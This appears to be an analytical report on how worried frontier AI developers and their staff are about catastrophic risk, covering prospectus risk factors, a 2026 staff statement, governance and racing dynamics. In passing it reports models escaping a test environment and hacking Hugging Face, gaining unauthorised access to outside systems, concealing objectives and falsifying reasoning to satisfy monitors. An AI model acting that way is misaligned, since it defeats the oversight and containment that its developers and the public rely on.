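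A difference of a few percentage points between two chief executives' estimates means very little. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities, himself included, are "just giving you their gut feeling". Larger differences can still affect what people do. Someone whose guess is 20 percent will probably accept more delay than someone whose guess is 1 percent, even if neither could defend the exact figure.

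### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics of the worried developers say their warnings serve as marketing, because a product that could end the world also sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Hubinger gave his estimate when Anthropic's planned share offering was thought to be weeks away, and many people took it for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios. Fear might also lead to regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with.

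One common reply to the claim that AI companies talk about extinction to sell AI is that most heads of large technology companies play down the risk, though they would have the same reason to talk it up. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the New Yorker the same year that the technology held no mystery for him and compared it to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

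This reply is only partly convincing. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warnings have distinguished Anthropic from its competitors as the company that takes safety seriously. That only works if competitors aren't giving the same warnings, so the silence of Microsoft and Nvidia also fits this account. The warnings also attract staff. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was responding to, had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation.

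The timing of the warnings is better evidence. Musk was warning about AI in 2014 and Altman in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and long before either had an AI product to sell. Altman's tone softened as OpenAI's business grew, whereas one would expect the opposite if fear brought in customers. Fear may have helped OpenAI recruit and raise money at the start and become a liability later, but in that case frightening the public is no longer good for business.

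Before a company first sells stock to investors, American law requires it to tell them in a prospectus what could go wrong, and it can be liable for what it leaves out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states on its opening pages that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Among the risk factors, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern, as Nolan reports.

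Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour in its models could introduce flaws into the next generation, because the models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It says the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Anthropic also admitted that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and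 validate safety measures.

Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of share offerings. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot". He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and always in the passive voice. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing its account of the danger with his own. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, which is to be expected because a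 prospectus is meant to inform investors.

The filing makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's warnings of extinction as a slogan, since a company has little to gain from frightening potential shareholders. But companies also have a legal reason to list too many risks, because they can be held liable for omitting one that later materialises and hardly ever for including one that doesn't. None of the warnings that reporters have quoted includes a probability, so they are compatible with a 25 percent risk and with a 0.1 percent one.

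SpaceX's filing is a useful comparison because Musk's public estimate is close to Amodei's and the same law applies to both companies. In SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May, the risk factors begin on page 26 and end by page 64. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, compared with 93 out of 335 for Anthropic, even though SpaceX also has to cover the risks of its rockets and satellites. Mills, writing five months after SpaceX filed, describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX had not. If so, two chief executives with similar estimates signed very different warnings, and how a company chooses to present itself probably explains more of the difference than what its leader believes.

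## How far staff differ, and how much their views count

Only two heads of frontier developers have given an estimate of the risk that can be traced to them, but many of the thousands of people who work for these companies have now commented publicly. Their signatures and statements allow a rough ranking of the companies by how worried their staff are. How much that ranking matters depends on who can stop a model at each company, and staff rarely can.

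### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier developers, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating this work, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

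The AI workers aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Many of the signatories are senior, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The list had 1,134 signatures when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy on the first day as *Pacing the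 Frontier* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including that of Ilya Sutskever, who has left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence.

On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by the number of its employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The table also shows the Future of Life Institute's count, by company, of signatures on the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

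| Company | July 2026 signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Signing rate | October 2025 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5, all at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 in an early count | No count | No rate | None |
| xAI | Conspicuously absent | No count | No rate | None |
| Z.ai | No count | No count | No rate | Its chief executive |
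| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No count | No count | No rate | None |

Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. This is the best available comparison of how worried staff are at different companies, because people at several of them responded to the same text on the same day.

### How much the signing rates reveal

LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable, since some people list employers they have left and some contractors list clients. But for Anthropic's signing rate to fall to OpenAI's, its true headcount would have to be about 16,300, nearly three times the LinkedIn figure, and an error that large seems unlikely. The mix of jobs could matter more. If 15 percent of researchers at each company signed and nobody else did, researchers would have to make up 65 percent of Anthropic's staff and 22 percent of OpenAI's to produce the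 two rates. Some difference of this kind is plausible, though a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic also signed.

Google's rate is less certain. Mowshowitz assumes Trask's headcount is for Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. If a third of the 199 signatories work outside Google DeepMind, its rate is about 1.3 percent.

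The way the statement spread probably widened the gaps. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and many employees presumably heard about it from colleagues. If ten people at a company sign initially and each signatory recruits an average of 0.5 colleagues, the total reaches 20 signatures. With an average of 0.8, it reaches 50. A moderate difference in enthusiasm, or just in how many friends the organisers have at each company, can therefore look like a large difference in belief.

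Signing may also have been easier at some companies than at others. Nearly a quarter of first-day signatories withheld their names, so some evidently saw a risk in signing. Anthropic employees may have worried less, because they could see their chief executive's name near the top of the list.

The signatories disagree, often within one company. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", while Dylan Moore, a colleague in robotics, wrote that the United States should maintain its edge. At Anthropic, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing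 could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

All of this is consistent with the text, which implies no particular estimate of the risk. The burden of developing the tools to slow down is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. Suppose the burden is 0.01 units, the harm is 10, and the tools would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The tools are then worth developing at any risk above 1 percent. People who put the risk at 2 percent and at 50 percent should both sign, though someone at 50 percent who distrusts governments might refuse.

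Mowshowitz approves of the vague wording because it let more people sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained about the opening line, which says a better future is "not guaranteed". He said it obscures a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and experts who put it above 90 percent.

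The October 2025 counts show how much support depends on what a statement asks for. Fifteen staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the call for a prohibition, but none of the companies' senior leaders did. Two more signatures at Google DeepMind would have put it ahead of Anthropic, so the numbers are too small to rank the companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes the same pattern in 2023, when leaders of AI companies signed the extinction statement but not a letter calling for a pause. Musk was the exception and supported the pause letter. Mowshowitz now singles out his company, xAI, as missing from the July statement. The absence could mean that xAI's staff are unworried, that few of them remain, or that they expect their employer to object.

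There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's, but only weak evidence that OpenAI's staff are more worried than Google's. The signatures from staff at Meta and xAI hardly support any ranking.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon, who signed the July statement, worked on training research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them directly. He resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a post that drew more than 100 million views. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His account and the signing rates both suggest that Anthropic staff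 worry more, but he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it hard to see his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually lead people to skip oversight steps. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead.

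Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10 percent in a post agreeing with Coxon. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fewer people noticed that he also said "the risk from present models is low" and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (NDTV, *AI could kill us all by decade end*). Axios cautions that inside a lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

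Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern about the risk rises with an employee's seniority. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop companies from halting their work. Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, had said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but express fear in private. If they are right, leaders' public statements understate their concern, and the average employee is less worried than the people making the decisions.

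Five of Anthropic's co-founders signed in July, compared with about one in ten of its employees, which is consistent with Marks's remark. But Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on prominent people, which would produce the same pattern whatever those people believed.

### Staff who think executives are out of touch

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave nearly the opposite picture, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were, and employees who knew what release would involve feared that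 executives would put profits first.

Both companies disputed that they were complacent. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Marks and the people who spoke to Mills may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Marks compared how concerned people are about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The employees in November complained about how well executives understood the danger from particular models. A chief executive could sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and still not know that a model had written a false account of its reasoning to satisfy its monitors, which is one of the behaviours the researchers described.

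They may also have had different people in mind. A senior employee on a research team is often a scientist who runs tests, while an executive may head sales or finance. Marks works at Anthropic, but the complaints came from several frontier companies, and Mills doesn't say which executives they were about. Opinions could also have changed between September and November, since recent breakthroughs inside both companies had shocked their researchers.

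One of the accounts may also be unrepresentative. Marks knows his own colleagues best, and employees who take their fears to a reporter are probably more worried and angrier with management than those who don't.

An anonymous survey of everyone at each company could settle much of this. It would need to record rank and type of job, and ask separately about the chance of extinction within a fixed period and the safety of the newest internal model. If Marks is right, estimates of extinction risk should rise with rank, even among people who don't do research. If the employees in November are right as well, executives should still rate the newest model as safer than the people who tested it do.

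### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys cover AI researchers in general. The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by the research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance, or 10 percent when asked specifically about such an outcome resulting from humanity losing control of advanced AI systems. As Nolan points out, the higher figure is similar to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's estimate was limited to ten years.

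A larger survey in 2023 covered 2,778 researchers. One version of its question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the respondents said 5 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. The typical researcher is therefore much less worried than Hubinger, but hundreds are probably at least as worried as he is.

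Selection effects can easily outweigh these differences. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question. Their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, as are people who choose to work at a company founded to make AI safe.

Knowledge of the arguments also varies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. That might explain some low estimates, but it does not show that they are wrong, since people who spend years on AI safety usually chose the subject because it already worried them.

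No public survey gives catastrophe estimates for each frontier developer's staff. The closest source is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most of the frontier staff saw a fairly clear path to that automation, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

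The interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Staff at frontier companies said their leaders encourage discussion of such scenarios, whereas one academic said that raising them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former employee of a frontier company attributed the difference to having watched progress from inside and seen earlier objections turn out false. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and that people there think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, is years away at best. If so, Chinese developers may be the least worried, but one professor's impression is weak evidence about a whole country.

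The interviews show that frontier staff take powerful AI more seriously than many academics do, and someone who expects it soon has more reason both to fear it and to want to build it. The study does not compare frontier companies with one another, and seven people would be too few to do so. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal networks and recommendations. People who find the subject silly are less likely to give up an hour to discuss it.

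### How hiring and resignations shift a company's average

A company's average estimate can change when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company's 1,000 employees have an average estimate of 10 percent, and 100 employees whose average is 30 percent resign. The average among the remaining 900 falls to 7.8 percent. If all 100 join a rival with 500 employees and an average of 15 percent, the rival's average rises to 17.5 percent. The gap between the companies grows from 5 percentage points to nearly 10, although they still employ the same people between them. If the 100 leave the industry instead, the industry's average estimate falls.

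Well-known departures fit each case. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and signed the July 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", so worried staff also leave the developer most concerned about the risk. Each such exit slightly lowers the average level of concern among the remaining staff, unless the company hires someone with similar views.

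A few famous resignations can't change the average view much at a company with ten thousand employees. They have a larger effect on a small safety team, especially if those who leave would have objected to a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff.

Hiring probably matters more, because it affects everyone at the company. Some lab staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often join frontier companies from academia. People who think advanced AI is impossible have little reason to apply, and people who think building it is indefensible presumably don't apply either. That leaves people who expect it to be powerful and think working on it is acceptable, either because they are optimistic or because they believe a careful company should build it first. Anthropic's reputation attracts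 more people with the second reason.

Marks's remark is some evidence against a strong effect from resignations at Anthropic. If worried employees mostly left, the senior staff who remained would tend to be the least worried. He reports the reverse, so either few of the worried leave, or working on the technology makes people more worried. A company could tell these explanations apart by asking new employees for a risk estimate when they join and again a year later.

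### Who can overrule whom

At xAI and Meta, the founder's estimate of catastrophic risk matters far more than the staff's average. Employees' beliefs affect a release only if they reach someone with the power to stop it, and at both companies that power rests largely with one person. Elon Musk holds about 42 percent of the economic rights in SpaceX, which owns xAI, but more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). He and a small group of insiders hold shares with ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public have one. Mark Zuckerberg also has super-voting shares in Meta. Meta's independent directors are to approve its safety criteria, but they have limited power to resist a controlling shareholder.

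Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is only one division of Google, and answers to Sundar Pichai, who sounds less worried in public. A survey of Google DeepMind's staff could therefore be accurate and still be of little use for predicting what Google will do.

Anthropic has divided control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group of experts with power to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, says the company wanted to change its corporate governance so that AI develops safely. Anthropic says that the trustees hold no equity and don't share in its profits, so they gain nothing directly from a release. They can change the board, and through it the chief executive, but they don't approve individual models.

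The founders have most of the remaining power. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described the plan, and the October 2026 prospectus gave the terms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

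In June, before Anthropic published these terms, Gioino reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) on an argument from Harvard Law School that investors could block the company's safety mission. Public shareholders have little chance of outvoting the founders' share, but they can sell their stock. A falling price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

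The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance.

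The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is very worried about catastrophic risk, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and this committee in September 2026. He has a vote on the committee, which can stop a release, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the board that runs the company. He also advises the government on AI standards, and in that role he will recuse himself from anything that concerns OpenAI.

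Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is strong enough for its task. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. When the group wrote, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. The restructuring agreements required that by late October one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. It's also unclear whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

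### What staff can do

Employees prepare much of what these boards see. They run the tests, write the risk assessments and advise on whether safeguards are adequate. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A chief executive can ignore the group's conclusion, but would then have to explain that decision to the safety committee, and perhaps later to a court. Employees' influence is hard to observe from outside because the only public sign of a successful objection may be a later release date.

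Staff can also give information to people outside the company. Current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed human extinction among the risks of losing control of AI systems. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since given such warnings more force. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under the law if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, so an employee can report a breach as a violation of the law rather than a difference of opinion. But the group considers that framework narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it largely covers models that OpenAI releases and not those it uses internally, which are the ones that frightened employees in November.

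Lawmakers have responded to staff more readily than boards have, at least in public. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement within a week and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). After Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". A law that binds every developer would also address the reason Marks gives for worried companies continuing to build, whereas an employee who persuades only one company to stop leaves its competitors free to continue.

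Employees have the most power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had full legal control, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within days he was chief executive again. The staff had no vote, but the company would have been worth little without them. A similar threat over safety would need similar numbers. A worried minority could still slow a project if its members were hard to replace, for instance because they ran the training of new models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads that work at Anthropic, signed the July statement, writing that it seemed prudent "to have the ability to slow down deliberately".

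## The case that the least worried developer sets the pace

Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the July 2026 statement and added a comment. In akrolsmir's copy of the comments, Wolfe writes that competition by default favours the company or country most willing to hurry and to "accept the most risk". If so, caution at four of five companies changes little, because the fifth goes ahead and gets the reward.

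Anthropic makes nearly the same argument in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy says that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. This forecast gives Anthropic a reason to keep building.

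### The argument in steps

People who apply the unilateralist's curse to AI reason roughly as follows:

1. Several developers can each build or release a dangerous system without the others' consent.
2. Their estimates of the risk differ.
3. When some of them hold back, the rest remain free to go ahead.
4. So the developer with the lowest estimate determines when everyone has to live with the system.

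The third step is the most open to dispute, because developers respond to one another. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it gets there first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If its rival rushes, it should rush too, since a 50 percent risk is better than 60. If its rival holds back, it should probably hold back as well, because winning would have to be worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

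If both countries see the risks this way, both can hold back and neither has a reason to change course. But if the second country doesn't believe the danger is real, it will rush whatever the first does, and it won't want an agreement to slow down. The first country's best response is then to rush too, and by its own figures the risk rises from 10 percent to at least 50 percent. One unworried government is therefore enough to start a race, whereas in Tan's model two equally worried rivals would race anyway.

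An agreement that needs every capable developer to join has a similar weakness, since any one of them can spoil it. If one spoils a joint pause, it will probably be the developer who sees the least danger. Bostrom and colleagues describe a pause that held, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research. The moratorium lasted until a conference in February 1975 settled on guidelines. AI companies would find such a pause harder because they have far more money at stake and have rivals abroad.

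Wolfe's proposed remedy fits this reasoning, under which persuading only the developers who are already worried would achieve little. Wolfe wants companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, and wants governments to develop ways to coordinate internationally that each side can verify.

However, Wolfe writes about accepting risk and Anthropic about weak protections, and neither mentions low worry. A developer might accept a large risk because it thinks the risk is small, but also because it badly wants to win or is running out of money. Chang Sun, a colleague of Wolfe's at OpenAI, worries that companies and countries will all move as fast as possible because they fear what the others will do. That could happen even if they all had the same high estimate of the risk. The insiders' statements are good evidence that people at the leading companies feel pressure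 from less careful rivals, but weak evidence that those rivals are less careful because they are less worried.

### Strong and weak versions

The strong version of the claim is that the least worried developer reaches each new capability first. The weak version is that another developer may get there first, but the least worried one follows closely enough that the others would risk falling behind if they waited.

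*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a formal model of competing firms, gives some support to the strong version. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. A firm that thinks doom is unlikely would presumably spend less on safety. Suppose two firms have 100 units each. If the unworried firm spends 5 on safety and the worried one spends 30, they have 95 and 70 left for speed. But if the worried firm had 150 units and still spent 30 percent on safety, it would have 105 for speed and would probably win. The strong version therefore depends on the firms having similar resources.

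The weak version of the argument requires only that the least worried developer be a few months behind the leader, even if it is neither the richest nor the most skilled.

### How a follower limits a leader's delay

Suppose the most worried of three developers is the first to reach a dangerous capability and wants to spend a year making it safe before release. The table shows when each developer would release the capability if left to itself.

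| Developer | Reaches the capability | Wants to wait | Would release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most worried | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| In between | Month 2 | 6 months | Month 8 |
| Least worried | Month 4 | Not at all | Month 4 |

The capability becomes available in month 4, and would do so even if the leader wanted to wait two years. After that, the leader's restraint affects only its own model.

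The first release comes from the developer with the shortest total of two times: the time it takes to reach the capability and the time it then chooses to wait. Being less worried shortens only the wait. If the least worried developer were ten months behind instead of four, the developer in between would release first, in month 8, and the least worried one would not affect the first release date.

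A leader may not be able to use even the full four months. If paying for the model takes two months of sales without an equivalent rival, the leader must release it in month 2. Companies that sell coding tools face this pressure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

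Anthropic's policy includes a limit of this kind. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead". If a significant lead means at least two months, a four-month lead would allow about two months of delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

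Carlsmith calls this kind of delay "burning a lead", and notes that it provides only as much time as the lead. A worried developer could instead drop out of the race, but the developers still racing would pose the same risks it wanted to avoid.

Measured leads suggest a limit of between four months and a year. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. *How far behind are open models?* puts the open-weight lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

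The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published for Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

All these lags are between released models. If a leader finished its model three months before releasing it, and a follower released an equivalent four months after that, the leader was seven months ahead. A leader can therefore probably delay for three months and stay ahead, whichever estimate is right. It usually can't do so for a full year unless its followers wait as well.

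A close follower need not be the least worried developer. The chief executive of Z.ai, which makes GLM 5.3, signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition. Z.ai's models still limit how long other companies can usefully withhold the same abilities, because it decided to release open weights. Its chief executive's estimate of the risk may have little to do with that limit.

### What each version predicts

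The two versions lead to different predictions about capability rankings, safety rules and delays.

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | The least worried developer leads | A worried developer may lead, with a less worried one a few months behind |
| Safety rules | The leader has the loosest rules, and others loosen theirs to catch up | A worried leader keeps strict rules until a follower gets close, or writes in exceptions for that case |
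| Delays | The leader rarely delays, and delays by others don't slow the frontier | The leader delays, but for less time than its lead, and for longer when its lead is longer |

The strong version of this claim is easier to refute. It is false if worried developers stay ahead of unworried ones with similar resources, and Anthropic's position among the leaders is already evidence against it.

That evidence doesn't refute the weak version, but the weak version makes a fairly precise prediction about delays. It would be wrong about a case in which a worried leader held a capability back for a year and a rival four months behind also held it back. It would also count against the weak version if leaders delayed equally long whether they were two or ten months ahead.

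A short delay proves little by itself, because the leader may have finished its safety work. Cases in which a company wanted more time but released early because a rival was close are more informative.

### Whether the least worried developer is able to act

The argument is weakest in assuming that the least worried developer can train a frontier model. An optimistic developer without enough chips or skilled staff has no more influence over frontier training than a country without aircraft has over geoengineering.

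Computing power is the main barrier to a new company with no fear of catastrophe. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace. Bogaart and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The new company would have to outbid these firms for chips. Carlsmith adds that the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrain developers who would not hold back voluntarily.

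Whether actors can take a step also depends partly on their earlier beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors cannot take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. Those who still can therefore favour it more than the original group did. In AI, as with hiring, this selection probably excluded people who objected to building superintelligence at all, but not worried people like Anthropic's founders.

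The need for skilled staff is also a barrier, though AI may be lowering it. Alex Cloud of Anthropic said in a comment on the July statement that he wrote his own code a year earlier, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. If models can do this at other developers, one whose best researchers have left could replace some of them with computing power. But the leading companies have the strongest models, so automation might instead put them further ahead.

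### Copying and open weights

The usual reply is that a follower doesn't have to repeat everything the leader did. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine, who had no means of building a bomb, pieced together the mechanism and published it. AI developers can similarly learn from rivals' papers and former employees, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

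Open weights lower the barrier much further, because a user needs no training run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, which would fit in the memory of about eighteen 80-gigabyte AI chips. Most individuals couldn't afford that many chips, but a small company or a criminal group with money easily could.

An open-weight release also weakens other developers' precautions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to it. The safeguards on other models then stop only people who don't know about the unrestricted model or can't run it. Removing those safeguards then adds much less risk, so a company under commercial pressure has less reason to keep them.

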